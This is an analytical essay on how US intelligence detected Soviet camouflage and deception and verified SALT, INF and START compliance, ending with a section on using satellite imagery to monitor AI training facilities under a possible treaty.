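Most analysts at NPIC looked for weapons and dealt with camouflage when it got in the way. In the 1970s the center also studied camouflage, concealment and deception around Soviet forces, weapons and installations in their own right. Its 1975 notice on the covered SS-16 vehicles was one small result of this work. James Bruce describes in *Studies in Intelligence* how the work twice grew into a specialty and then faded.

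The US Navy studied Soviet deception in 1946 and the intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate in 1957, but neither effort led to a lasting group. Interest rose when William Casey became Director of Central Intelligence in 1981. Casey had written about deception in the American Revolution, and President Reagan shared his interest in the subject. In 1983 Reagan signed a directive ordering the agencies to train and assign people to analyze Soviet camouflage and deception.

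The CIA set up its first analytic group on deception in 1982, with fewer than ten analysts. An early joint project examined what Soviet spies had given away about American satellites, including the KH-11 manual that William Kampiles sold. Analysts needed to know which pictures they could still trust if Moscow knew how a satellite worked. By 1985 the CIA had a seven-day course on deception, and the agencies had completed a two-volume estimate of Soviet strategic deception.

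Many people in the CIA resisted studying Soviet deception. Some managers wanted the staff for other work. Officers who ran spies remembered James Angleton, the former head of counterintelligence, whose belief in an all-encompassing Soviet plot had damaged their operations. At a conference in 1984, some 75 officials argued over whether the Soviets had ever tried strategic deception against the United States, or could, and hardly anyone changed sides. In his report on the conference, Bruce sorted the participants into believers, non-believers and agnostics.

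Casey left in January 1987, and the CIA soon broke up the group, but its training proved useful once more. In 1990 a fire appeared to have disabled a Libyan chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and American intelligence reported it as out of action. A recent graduate of the course checked whether the fire had been faked and found that the burn marks on the walls were paint, the smoke came from tires, and the plant still worked. The correction caused an argument because it exposed the earlier mistake. An analyst who uncovers a successful deception usually shows that a colleague was wrong, which may help explain why the specialty had few supporters.

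James Woolsey, who became director in 1993, asked about deception training and learned that the CIA had dropped it. In 1994 he ordered the agencies to rebuild their work on deception. They completed an estimate in 1998 of ten countries' ability to hide from and mislead American intelligence, and in 2000 a new committee used it to plan countermeasures. A graduate program graduated more than 750 people between 2002 and 2015, but other work on deception declined from the early 2000s. Bruce attributes the decline partly to the subject not fitting neatly into any department, and partly to managers coming to feel that every analyst should handle deception, which made specialists seem less necessary. He also says that terrorism and other immediate threats took priority for funding.

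Bruce wanted the specialty back, so his account is partly an argument for his own profession, and he wrote it without access to the classified records. His strongest statistic is a success rate above 90 percent, from a study of 161 deceptions between 1914 and 1972. That period includes both world wars, and a commander under attack has less time to check a picture than a treaty monitor, who can look again next month. Bruce also found that successful denial contributed to all eight intelligence failures he examined, but a sample of only failures cannot show how often attempts at denial did not work.

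India's 1998 nuclear test, which is on his list of eight, took place during the revival, when the United States had a committee, a budget and trained people for this problem. Specialists may improve the odds of seeing through concealment, but they could not help with a site that nobody was watching closely.

### The same work with commercial satellites

By 2026 anyone with enough money could buy optical satellite images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters and radar images with a resolution of about 25. Both are sharper than the first Gambit's photographs, which only a few thousand Americans had clearance to see. Outside analysts, such as those who followed the work at Iran's Pickaxe Mountain in 2026, now use the same steps NPIC used.

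Software can take over much of the searching. In a 2017 experiment at the University of Missouri, Marcum, Davis and colleagues trained a neural network on fewer than 100 examples of missile sites in China, then ran it over about 89,000 square kilometers of the country's southeast (*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites using deep convolutional neural networks*). The network narrowed 19.6 million small image tiles to about 2,100 candidate sites, which four people with no experience of imagery analysis checked in 42 minutes on average. Using the network with human review was about 81 times faster than searching by eye, and nearly as accurate.

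The software needed so few examples because air defense sites, like the launch sites at Novosibirsk, repeat a distinctive layout. A one-of-a-kind project such as Yamantau gives software much less to learn from. The accuracy score, which accounts for both missed sites and false alarms, was about 90 percent. That is excellent for a first search, but a treaty monitor would still want people to examine the doubtful cases and satellites to image them again.

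Software also allows cross-checking on a scale that NPIC could not have attempted. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) used it to find ships in radar and optical images from 2017 to 2021, then compared them with the positions that ships broadcast by radio. Between 72 and 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in the public tracking data. Many may have had no duty to broadcast, so a missing signal alone did not prove wrongdoing. But a ship whose captain switched off the transmitter to avoid notice still appeared in the radar images, without a matching broadcast.

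## How much the concealment hid

Amrom Katz, a former head of the verification section of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote in *Verification and SALT* (1979) that American analysts had "never found anything that the Russians have successfully hidden". The remark is true by definition, but it points to a problem with the evidence. The record includes only the covers, nets and dummies that analysts detected, so the number of hidden sites they found does not show how many more there were.

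Analysts exposed a lot of Soviet camouflage with special imaging techniques, but they could not tell from those cases what share of it they had exposed. Supporters of SALT II tended to overlook this. Paul Bennett, for example, argued in an article kept in the CIA's files that these techniques would reveal any hidden facility.

A second source can help if it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose satellites have found 90 sites, and a defector who has never seen the pictures names 20, of which 18 are among the 90. The satellites then seem to have found about nine-tenths of the sites, so the total is about

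90 × 20 / 18 = 100.

This works only if the defector was no more likely to know about the visible sites than about the hidden ones. During the 1970s the United States seldom had a second source this good. It got better ones later, from inspectors, defectors and Soviet treaty declarations.

### Why Katz thought the Soviets had helped

In a paper for the National Reconnaissance Office, written after August 1970, Katz argued that American intelligence owed much of its success to "a peculiar form of Soviet cooperation". A weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so Moscow needed Washington to have a roughly correct idea of its forces. The Soviet government could not easily provide this itself. It could parade missiles through Red Square, but that showed only what kinds existed, not how many.

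Public figures on Soviet forces came from the United States rather than the Soviet Union. The Secretary of Defense published estimates every year, and Congress and the trade press discussed them. Katz noted that even Soviet participants in international meetings used the American figures. He suggested that if no information had escaped the Soviet Union, Washington might have underestimated Soviet strength and started something disastrous for both countries.

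Katz did not claim that the Soviets had made monitoring easy. They wanted to reveal some things and hide others, but they could not control which of these American cameras recorded. He worried that past success would be a poor guide to the future if Moscow stopped wanting to be seen. A 1970 CIA report expected continued success partly because it assumed that the Soviets would go on building and deploying missiles as they had before.

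The argument fits the late 1960s, when the Soviet missile force was growing fast and the Soviet Union had good reason to show it off. It fits 1961 less well, because the Soviet Union then had only a handful of intercontinental missiles and the Missile Troops were telling builders to hide their sites from the start. A simpler explanation for the American success is that silos are very hard to hide.

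Analysts who heard Katz's scheme for hiding 500 missiles in ordinary factories usually objected that somebody would find at least one. If each factory has an independent 1 percent chance of discovery, the chance of hiding all 500 missiles is 0.99 to the 500th power, or about 0.7 percent. Katz replied that the cases were not independent, because people who hide many things successfully get better at it. That is fair, but dependence also helps the searcher, because one discovery shows what to look for at the other 499 factories. The weakness in the objection is that finding one missile would prove a violation but not reveal whether there were 499 more.

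### Hiders and finders

Katz's answer was an experiment he had proposed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1961, in an article he attached to his later paper. The exercise would use about a quarter of a million square miles of the United States, an area slightly smaller than Texas. One team would secretly build missile sites there within a set time. A second team, kept apart from the first, would try to find them with a limited set of techniques and limited effort.

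He wanted Army engineers to hide things and an Air Force reconnaissance wing to look for them. The two services already competed and kept secrets from each other. Each round would shape the next. The results would show what inspection could not do, so that nobody oversold it in a treaty, and would help set thresholds for what counted as suspicious. The exercises could also test whether inspectors were still paying attention. If the idea worked, NATO could join in, and eventually NATO and the Warsaw Pact could play against each other.

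The experiment would have supplied the total number of hidden sites, which is missing from the real record. If the Army built 20 sites and the Air Force found 15, the detection rate would be 75 percent. With so few sites, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent. The experiment would also have tested American soldiers hiding things in America, so its rate might not have applied to Soviet concealment. Katz saw part of this problem. He thought the officials who imagined Soviet cheating were too upright to be good at it, and wanted hiders who enjoyed dirty tricks.

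By 1970 Katz had presented the idea to about a hundred audiences and asked each whether they would rather hide or find. At least 95 percent chose hiding, including people who worked in reconnaissance, though this shows only which side they expected to win. The arms control agency ran inspection exercises called Cloud Gap, but Katz said they were not what he had asked for. He feared it was now too late for a study of deception, because it would look unfriendly during the SALT talks.

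### The Senate's judgment in 1979

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) set out what the committee thought the United States could monitor under SALT II, rating its confidence as high, high-moderate, moderate or low. The ratings described the size of the likely error or the chance of detection, so a low rating did not mean a violation would be militarily significant.

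Given Soviet practices at the time, the committee had high or high-moderate confidence that the United States could monitor most of the limits on numbers. It considered limits on the quality of weapons far harder to monitor, but still thought most could be monitored with high to moderate confidence. It had only low confidence in monitoring a few provisions. The public findings do not name them, so senators had to read the classified report to identify them.

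Much depended on the phrase "under current Soviet practices." The committee expected the Soviets to continue nearly all their concealment and perhaps add to it. It warned that changes in those practices could reduce confidence even in the counts, and that the treaty allowed some of these changes. It still concluded that the treaty helped, because without one the Soviets would be free to hide anything.

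The committee's two main examples of past surprises involved weapons whose launchers the United States had counted. They were the SS-19, which fitted into a slightly enlarged silo, and the SS-N-8, a submarine missile with a longer range than expected. In 1972 the United States had allowed the Soviet Union more missile submarines partly because Soviet submarines had farther to travel. The SS-N-8's range made that distance matter less.

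To avoid more surprises, the committee wanted outside experts to invent ways of cheating. The experts would learn roughly as much about American intelligence as the Soviets were likely to know, and analysts would use their schemes to draw up a list of warning signs. This was a version of Katz's contest in which nobody would actually hide anything.

### Silos and submarines

Moscow later declared the size of its forces in two detailed exchanges of data, one with the INF Treaty of 1987 and the other with START in 1991. The American figures in the table come from different sources and years, and the secret estimates may have been better than the published ones.

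| Object | American figure | Soviet declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based ICBM launchers | about 1,400 | 1,398 |
| Missile submarines | 62 | 62 |
| Launchers on those submarines | about 940 | 940 |
| SS-20 launchers at bases | 441 | 405 |
| SS-20 missiles, with reserves | 441 to about 2,200 | 650 |
| SS-12 missiles | 110 to 120 | 220 at bases, 506 elsewhere |
| SS-23 missiles | 20 | 167 at bases, 33 elsewhere |

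The first three American figures are the Pentagon's published counts from the mid-1980s, and the matching Soviet figures describe the force in September 1990. Of the 1,398 launchers, 1,077 were silos and the rest were mobile.

The close match between the American and Soviet figures is weaker evidence than it seems. Washington published its estimates, so a government with 50 secret silos could have declared the American number. Moscow had also given figures for SALT II in June 1979, so American analysts in the 1980s already had Soviet numbers to work from. The American count from the mid-1970s is a better test, because Moscow had not yet supplied any total. Analysts then counted about 1,400 silo launchers, excluding those for the oldest missiles. In 1979, after those missiles were gone, Moscow declared 1,398.

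The evidence from after 1991 is stronger. Ukraine and Kazakhstan inherited some of the missile fields, and neither had much reason to keep Moscow's secrets. No undeclared silos have come to light in either country. Inspectors also visited the declared bases under START, though they had no right to search the country freely for others.

Forecasts were much less accurate than counts, usually for reasons other than concealment. According to an April 1989 CIA review reprinted in Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the intelligence agencies predicted in 1975 that the Soviets would replace over 90 percent of their missiles and bombers within ten years, but the Soviets replaced less than 60 percent. Of 17 weapons whose service dates the agencies had predicted since 1970, ten arrived later than predicted, six on time and one early. The reviewers blamed technical trouble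 in Soviet programs, the effect of arms control and a poor understanding of what the Soviet military wanted.

### Missiles in storage

The INF Treaty's declaration, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987), gives numbers and coordinates for each Soviet base. It lists 48 SS-20 bases with 405 launchers. The American figure of 441 was 36 higher, equal to four bases of nine launchers each. Moscow also declared 68 launchers at Sarny, a site for destroying them, so the Soviets had probably closed some bases before the count. Either way, American analysts had come within a tenth of the declared number, even though the launchers were mobile.

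American agencies had no comparable method for counting the missiles themselves. Reason's *Trust But Verify*, a hostile account of the treaty, reports that they assumed anything from one to five SS-20s for each launcher, or 441 to 2,205 missiles for 441 launchers. Moscow declared 650, of which 245 were not deployed, and one depot at Kolosovo in Belorussia held 144 of them. The CIA assembled a file titled *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988) for a Senate hearing in February 1988, but three pages after its cover sheet remain secret.

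Of the 1,752 missiles that Moscow declared across all the types banned by the INF Treaty, 895 were not deployed. A monitor who counted only the missiles at operating bases would therefore have missed just over half. In *After SALT-2 Pact Can America Keep Tabs on Russian Violations?*, Moss (1979) reports that Katz had made a similar point about SALT's limits on launchers.

The shorter-range SS-12 shows how easily people confused launchers with missiles. The day after the signing, the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* listed 110 to 120 SS-12 missiles. Moscow declared 115 launchers at bases, so the newspaper had probably mislabeled a good count of launchers as missiles. There were 726 missiles, more than six times the number of launchers.

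Even the count of SS-23 launchers was much too low. The newspaper reported 20 missiles, all in Belorussia, but Moscow declared 82 launchers at bases, including two bases in East Germany. The published figure may have been out of date, because the SS-23 had entered service only in 1985. A declaration of more weapons than outsiders had counted is especially convincing, because a government gains little by inventing extra missiles that it then has to destroy.

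When Moscow declared less than the Americans expected, the gap was harder to interpret, because the estimate could have been too high or the Soviets could have been hiding the difference. Reason's account suggested that they might keep SS-20s out of sight or put them in SS-25 canisters. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) records that the Soviet Union destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s in May 1991, which proves that the declared missiles existed and are gone. The four missiles beyond the declared total probably came from the factory at Votkinsk, which had 36 in production when Moscow compiled its figures.

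The Soviet Union may have hidden some SS-20s, but its breakup makes a large secret reserve unlikely. Thirty of the 48 SS-20 bases were in what became Belarus and Ukraine, as was the Kolosovo depot, and no hidden missiles have turned up there. A total ban also made hiding them less useful, since crews could not train with the missile in the open without exposing a violation.

The declaration did leave out some SS-23s. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had some, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too, about 70 missiles in all. Moscow had transferred them before signing the treaty and argued that it no longer owned them. The United States learned of them after governments in Eastern Europe had changed, not because inspectors had found a mistake in the Soviet figures.

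A declaration also describes only one date. The SS-16s at Plesetsk were apparently gone before both exchanges, so neither could show how many had been there.

### Warheads

Warheads were even harder to count, because they are small and can stay indoors for years, and a full bunker looks much the same from above as an empty one. Analysts could find the main storage sites by their fences and guard posts, but they had to estimate the contents from the number of missiles and bombers and from guesses about how much uranium and plutonium the Soviet Union had made.

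In 1992 a CIA official told Congress that the former Soviet Union had about 30,000 nuclear warheads, give or take 5,000. That margin was about half of the 10,271 warheads that START counted on all Soviet missiles and bombers. The START figure did not reduce this uncertainty, because it came from a rule that assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile or bomber, and neither side had to declare its reserves.

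The following year Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, said the Soviet stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986, about 12,000 more than Western specialists had generally believed. Mikhailov was in a position to know, but he was seeking American money for surplus Russian uranium and had some reason to emphasize how much there was. Russia has never published an inventory that would let anyone check his figure. If he was even roughly right, the United States had missed more warheads than the Soviet Union had on its long-range missiles and bombers.

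According to Katz, a Soviet diplomat told him at a 1962 conference in Ghana that the Soviets had recently found a cache of German bombs and shells near Kursk. Removing it by freight train took months. The Germans had left it there during the war, so thousands of tons of explosives had lain undiscovered for at least 17 years in a country whose police could search wherever they liked.

### The biological weapons program

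The largest known failure of satellite monitoring involved work inside buildings that satellites could photograph. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its biological weapons program through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that also made vaccines and medicines. Fermenters for vaccines and for weapons can be housed in the same kind of building. Yamantau posed a similar problem, but building inside a mountain was at least obviously unusual.

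In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but it did not know how large the program was or how much of it Biopreparat ran. The United States later learned this mainly from former Biopreparat officials. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the organization's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described a program that had employed tens of thousands.

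Pasechnik and Alibek agreed on the main points, although defectors can exaggerate and a new host government may reward them for it. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin also acknowledged that the program had continued in violation of the convention. This admission embarrassed his own country, so it deserves more weight than the earlier denials.

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which broke the ABM Treaty, was too large to hide, and American satellites found it during construction. Katz, who wanted better spies and defectors, had warned around 1970 that the success of satellites was drawing money and attention away from other intelligence sources. He complained that satellites could photograph a weapon only once the Soviets had finished it and taken it outside on a clear day.

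## Whether the secrecy meant an intent to cheat

American satellites photographed the canvas at Severodvinsk and the nets at Plesetsk, so nobody disputed that Soviet crews were hiding things, but Americans disagreed about why. Some thought the covers were part of a plan to evade the limits Moscow had just accepted. Others thought a secretive army was protecting its weapons from spies and attack, as it had done before there were any limits.

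### Sullivan, Team B and the suspicious reading

*Deception Alleged in First Arms Talks* (Middleton, 1979) reported a charge by David Sullivan, a former CIA analyst, that Moscow had deceived Nixon and Kissinger during SALT I. Sullivan argued that the Americans had made concessions and overlooked loopholes that let the Soviet Union camouflage a nuclear expansion. Phyllis Schlafly's partisan column *Faulty U.S. Intelligence* quotes him on "massive operational concealments and ruses". According to the column, he had resigned from the CIA after admitting that he gave a classified report to an aide of Senator Henry Jackson.

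The best-known loophole allowed the SS-19. In 1972 the Soviet delegation refused to define a "heavy" missile. On the last day of the talks, the Americans declared on their own that they would count as heavy any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one, the SS-11. The SS-11 had a volume of 69 cubic meters, according to the Heritage Foundation, and the SS-19 turned out to have a volume of about 100 cubic meters. Sidney Graybeal, the former American commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets had refused because they knew full well how big their new missile was.

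Moscow refused openly, which gave the American side warning, so this looks more like hard bargaining than deception. Kissinger had presented the limit on silo dimensions to Congress as a safeguard, and senators arguably had more reason to feel misled by their own government than by Moscow.

In 1976 the Director of Central Intelligence asked a panel of outsiders, Team B, to assess Soviet aims. The U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976) concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority in every branch of the military and regarded SALT as a way to compete more effectively. The panel accused U.S. intelligence agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders reasoned like American ones, and of relying too much on data from satellites and other technical sources. This was an argument about motive, and a government that wants superiority may still keep an agreement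 that leaves it room to compete.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* accepted some of the panel's criticisms, especially on technical intelligence, but found that the panel's members represented only one segment of opinion.

The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* argued, much as Team B had, that Moscow used the agreements to legitimize a buildup it had already begun. That would not be cheating if the limits allowed the buildup. President Reagan's reports to Congress went further and listed specific breaches, such as the SS-16s at Plesetsk. But even a proven breach does not show that Moscow was planning it when it signed the agreements.

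### What the commissioners thought

Graybeal had spent 14 years at the CIA working on foreign missiles and space programs before he joined the arms control agency. He told the senators in September 1979 that he did not believe Moscow would sign an agreement it planned to cheat on. The other side might always find out, he said, and cheating could also delay a weapon, add to its cost and make it less reliable, because its designers could not test it in the best way.

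He did expect the Soviets to press an agreement to its limits. He said the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention that meant little to them. If he was right, Soviet leaders would have cared little about Schlesinger's 1975 complaint that concealment violated this spirit.

Team B might have called Graybeal's reasoning mirror-imaging. The Soviet biological weapons program, which grew after Moscow joined the convention against such weapons, is a serious counterexample. But that convention did not provide for routine inspections, so the risk of discovery was low. Graybeal's argument is more convincing for silos and submarines, which satellites could count.

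The State Department's compliance papers of 1978 and 1979 dealt with each complaint separately and avoided the question of Soviet character. They generally reported that the practice had stopped or that new information had settled the matter. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, gave the same summary and added that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance. Both commissioners had some interest in showing that their commission worked.

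Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense when SALT I was signed, disagreed. He wrote in *Reader's Digest* in December 1977 that the Soviets had "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously" violated their treaties. Graybeal thought Laird had stretched the facts considerably.

### Habits older than the treaty

The Missile Troops had camouflage instructions in 1961, more than ten years before the first SALT agreements, so Soviet commanders had reasons to use covers that did not depend on a treaty. This supports the explanation that the secrecy was habitual, but it does not rule out a plan to cheat, since a government that decided to cheat would have used the skills its army already had.

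In *Soviet Strategic Deception 1955-1981*, Michael Mihalka argues that hiding nuclear forces from enemy war planners became strategic deception once the two governments were bargaining over the number and quality of those forces, even if crews kept hiding them the same way as before. His definition depends on the effect of the concealment rather than the motive, so two Americans could agree that a camouflage net was deceptive and still disagree about whether Moscow meant to cheat.

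Mihalka also finds that Soviet leaders tended to exaggerate their forces when weak and play them down when strong. At an air display in July 1955, 29 long-range bombers flew past Western visitors, although later estimates put the operational force at only ten. The episode shows that Soviet leaders were willing to mislead Americans about numbers. But Mihalka concedes that little evidence directly connects Soviet deployments with a program of deception, so he has to infer intent from what the Soviets built and claimed.

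Soviet officers also kept secrets from their own diplomats. The journalist John Newhouse reported in *Cold Dawn* (1973) that during the SALT I talks, General Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked that the Americans not discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on his own delegation. The Americans already knew about these weapons, so he was not hiding them from treaty monitors. The request is good evidence that the secrecy was habitual, although a general who planned to cheat would probably have hidden the plan from the diplomats too.

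Habit would explain a steady level of concealment better than it explains the increase during 1974. Concealment may have increased because Soviet crews had more to hide. They were testing several new missiles, and much of the new concealment was at test ranges. A government that wanted extra silos or wider ones would have had more reason to cover its operational missile fields, but American complaints from the period do not mention a cover over an operational silo. The canvas over submarine hull sections is more consistent with an intent to cheat, because SALT I limited submarines.

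The removal of the net over the test silo is also ambiguous, because it is unclear whether the work underneath was already finished.

### Fifty-one old launchers

The clearest Soviet breach of the SALT I rules involved no concealment. Soviet crews should have finished dismantling 51 old land-based launchers by about 1 March 1976 to make up for new submarines, but they had finished only eight by then, according to the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976).

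The United States decided to complain, but before it did, the Soviets acknowledged that they had not finished dismantling 41 old launchers and promised to do so by 1 June. They also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then.

On 1 June Moscow reported that all 51 had been dismantled. By the CIA's strict count, this was not true. In early October, when 67 should have been finished, the agency could confirm only 39 as fully dismantled, which left at least 12 of the original 51 unconfirmed.

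Crews had essentially finished dismantling another 20 launchers but had left equipment or dismantled parts at the sites. If these count, the total is 59, close to the 61 that Moscow claimed in late September. The Soviets seem to have counted a launcher as dismantled once it could no longer fire, and left the cleanup for later.

The columnist Jack Anderson called the June report an outright lie. Graybeal called the missed deadline the only clear violation he knew of, but pointed out that it broke the agreed procedures rather than the limit on launchers. Raymond McCrory, who ran the CIA's SALT support staff, told the senators there was no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more operational launchers than the agreement allowed.

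A more likely explanation than cheating is that the shipyards worked faster than the demolition crews. In about six months, five new submarines with 72 launchers began sea trials, which raised the number of old launchers that had to be demolished or under demolition from 51 to 123. By October the CIA could see work at sites with 108 of them. Leaving the old launchers standing would also have been a strange way to cheat, because they were for obsolete missiles and stood in the open at sites that American satellites were photographing.

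The admission is only modest evidence of honesty, because satellites would have exposed the delay anyway. Still, Howard Stoertz, a senior CIA analyst, thought the admission had been difficult for Moscow and must have needed approval from the highest level.

Moscow had also filed an inaccurate report earlier. After new procedures took effect in July 1974, it said it had properly dismantled some surplus missile-defense launchers at a test range, although its dismantling of several did not meet the rules. Neither case added usable weapons, but both were good reasons to check Soviet reports against pictures.

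The Soviets asked about 177 American launchers for the retired Atlas and Titan I missiles. Washington had deactivated them by 1966 and considered them outside the agreement. Buchheim admitted that some were still substantially intact, and joked that Americans saw nothing wrong with this "because we are the good guys".

### The satellites that seemed to go blind

American officials attributed the supposed 1975 laser attacks on their satellites' infrared sensors to fires at broken gas pipelines. A real attack would have been interference with national technical means of verification, and much harder to excuse than a camouflage net.

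The Heritage Foundation found the pipeline explanation unconvincing. It cited a report in Aviation Week that military weather satellites had shown no natural source strong enough, and that the energy was 10 to 1,000 times that of a missile launch or a fire. It also noted that the sources, in the western Soviet Union, did not match any known test facility, though that fits a pipeline better than a laser experiment.

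A rough calculation suggests that a pipeline fire could be that bright. A large pipeline carrying 15 billion cubic meters of gas a year delivers about 475 cubic meters a second, and burning that gas would release around 17 gigawatts. The exhaust of a missile with 2 million newtons of thrust and an exhaust speed of 2,500 meters a second carries about 2.5 gigawatts. A gas fire also gives off a larger share of its energy as radiation, so it could easily look tens of times brighter than a launch. The top of Aviation Week's range is harder to explain, except perhaps in the first minutes, when gas under pressure rushes out of the break. On balance, the official explanation is more likely, but the government did not publish the sensor data that would settle it.

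### How much a cover should raise suspicion

Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent suspicion that a government is cheating at a site. If a cheat would cover the site 90 percent of the time and a merely secretive government 70 percent, the suspicion after the analyst sees a cover should be

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.74,

or about 24 percent. The cover hardly matters, because both kinds of government use covers so often. An open site is more informative. A cheat would leave it open 10 percent of the time and a secretive government 30 percent, so the suspicion falls to about 8 percent.

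Other observations would separate the two explanations better. All the percentages in this table are illustrative.

| Observation | Chance if cheating | Chance if only secretive | Suspicion, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cover over the site | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| No cover | 10% | 30% | 8% |
| Covers only where a limit applies | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| A cover just before a limited step, removed just after | 60% | 20% | 43% |
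| Cover removed after a complaint, with the work still unfinished | 20% | 60% | 8% |

Besides what the treaties limited, Soviet crews hid air defense equipment, railroad spurs at a missile factory and the inside of Yamantau, none of which SALT restricted. This favors habit, rather than an intent to cheat, as the explanation. The case for habit could be even stronger than this evidence suggests, because American analysts looked hardest at sites that mattered for the treaties and may have missed a good deal of concealment elsewhere.

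An analyst can also easily count the same evidence twice. If ten covered sites were ten independent observations, they would raise the suspicion from 20 percent to about 76 percent. But if one general ordered all ten covers, the analyst learns little more from ten than from one.

A government that encrypted only the test data relevant to a limit would look much more suspicious than one that encrypted everything. But the United States could not complain about particular channels without revealing which ones it could read and needed, as Graybeal warned the senators.

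An analyst's initial suspicion matters more than any single cover. With the same likelihoods of 90 and 70 percent, an analyst who initially sees a 5 percent chance of an intent to cheat ends at about 6 percent, and one who starts at 60 percent ends at about 66. Graybeal and Team B could therefore have looked at the same net, reasoned correctly and still disagreed.

Everard goes further in *Arms Control Discourse* and treats the change in how Washington handled compliance from Carter to Reagan as a symptom of a change in world view. This view has some merit, but the evidence also changed. By 1984 the Reagan administration had pictures that the Carter administration had lacked, showing the Krasnoyarsk radar and ground cleared for SS-16 launchers.

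### What Soviet sources have added

In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the Krasnoyarsk radar was an open violation of the ABM Treaty. According to later Russian accounts, planners knew that the inland site broke the treaty but chose it because building in the far north would have cost more. The Soviet leadership was therefore willing to break an arms agreement knowingly, in this case by building a radar far too big to hide.

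In a memorandum from May 1990, Lev Zaikov, a member of the Politburo, described the secret biological weapons program to Mikhail Gorbachev. The memorandum is in the papers of Vitaly Kataev, an arms specialist on the Communist Party's staff. The program was also a deliberate breach, but officials had hidden it carefully.

With these admissions, it is possible to compare what the Soviets hid with what broke the rules.

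| Case | Hidden? | Did the activity itself break an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| SS-16s at Plesetsk after SALT II | Yes | Probably |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | No | Yes |
| Late dismantling, 1976 | No | Yes, the agreed procedures |
| Mobile missile tests, early 1970s | Yes | No |
| Yamantau | Yes | No known breach |

The six cases do not suggest that concealment was a reliable sign of cheating, or that openness was a sign of compliance. However, they are too few for statistics, and all are well known because something about them alarmed the Americans.

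Other Soviet sources bear on Team B's larger claim about superiority. In 2008 the researcher Pavel Podvig used Kataev's papers to show that Soviet missiles of the 1970s were less accurate than many Americans had feared, and that the buildup had left Moscow unable to destroy the American silos in a first strike. In 1995 John Hines and colleagues published interviews with former Soviet officers and weapons designers, and concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness. Those interviewed had reason to make their country look defensive, but the technical documents Podvig used are harder to dismiss. Neither work explains why crews put up particular covers.

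The best evidence of intent would be the orders for the 1974 concealment or the minutes of a meeting that discussed it. Historians have not published either, and much of the military archive is still closed. It is also unclear who decided to keep the SS-16s at Plesetsk after 1979. The leadership may have chosen to break SALT II from the day it signed, or it may have left an existing force in place while it waited for the United States to ratify the treaty, which never happened.

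## What an AI training facility shows to satellites

A treaty that limited the training of large AI models would need something to count, as SALT counted silos. Buildings are easier to count than AI chips, which are the obvious unit but, like warheads, are small and kept indoors. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, and their power and cooling equipment usually sits outdoors around the building.

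*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for checking such a treaty. A monitor would have to track new chips from the factory, watch how declared facilities use theirs, and find undeclared chips. Satellites would help mainly with the last task. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips could fill one of the largest sites of 2026 or hundreds of small ones.

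*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes using visual and infrared satellite images to search for AI training facilities. It also suggests that governments promise not to interfere with the satellites, as START required. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes combining such images with inspections of suspect sites, which SALT did not allow.

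How much satellites could help depends on where the treaty sets its limit. The strictest of the eight proposals would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which satellites will not find.

### A gigawatt site from above

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of large AI data centers. In late November 2026 it covered 96 sites with a combined power capacity of 19.6 gigawatts (GW), above New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. The table lists four of the largest. "Computer power" is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, in megawatts (MW). The last column shows that power divided by the site's computing capacity.

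| Site | Owner | Computer power | Capacity in H100 equivalents | Watts per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,268 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 851 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 809 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 827 |

Cooling and other equipment typically raise a site's total power demand to about 1.3 times that of its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub*. At that ratio, Abilene can draw a little over 1 GW.

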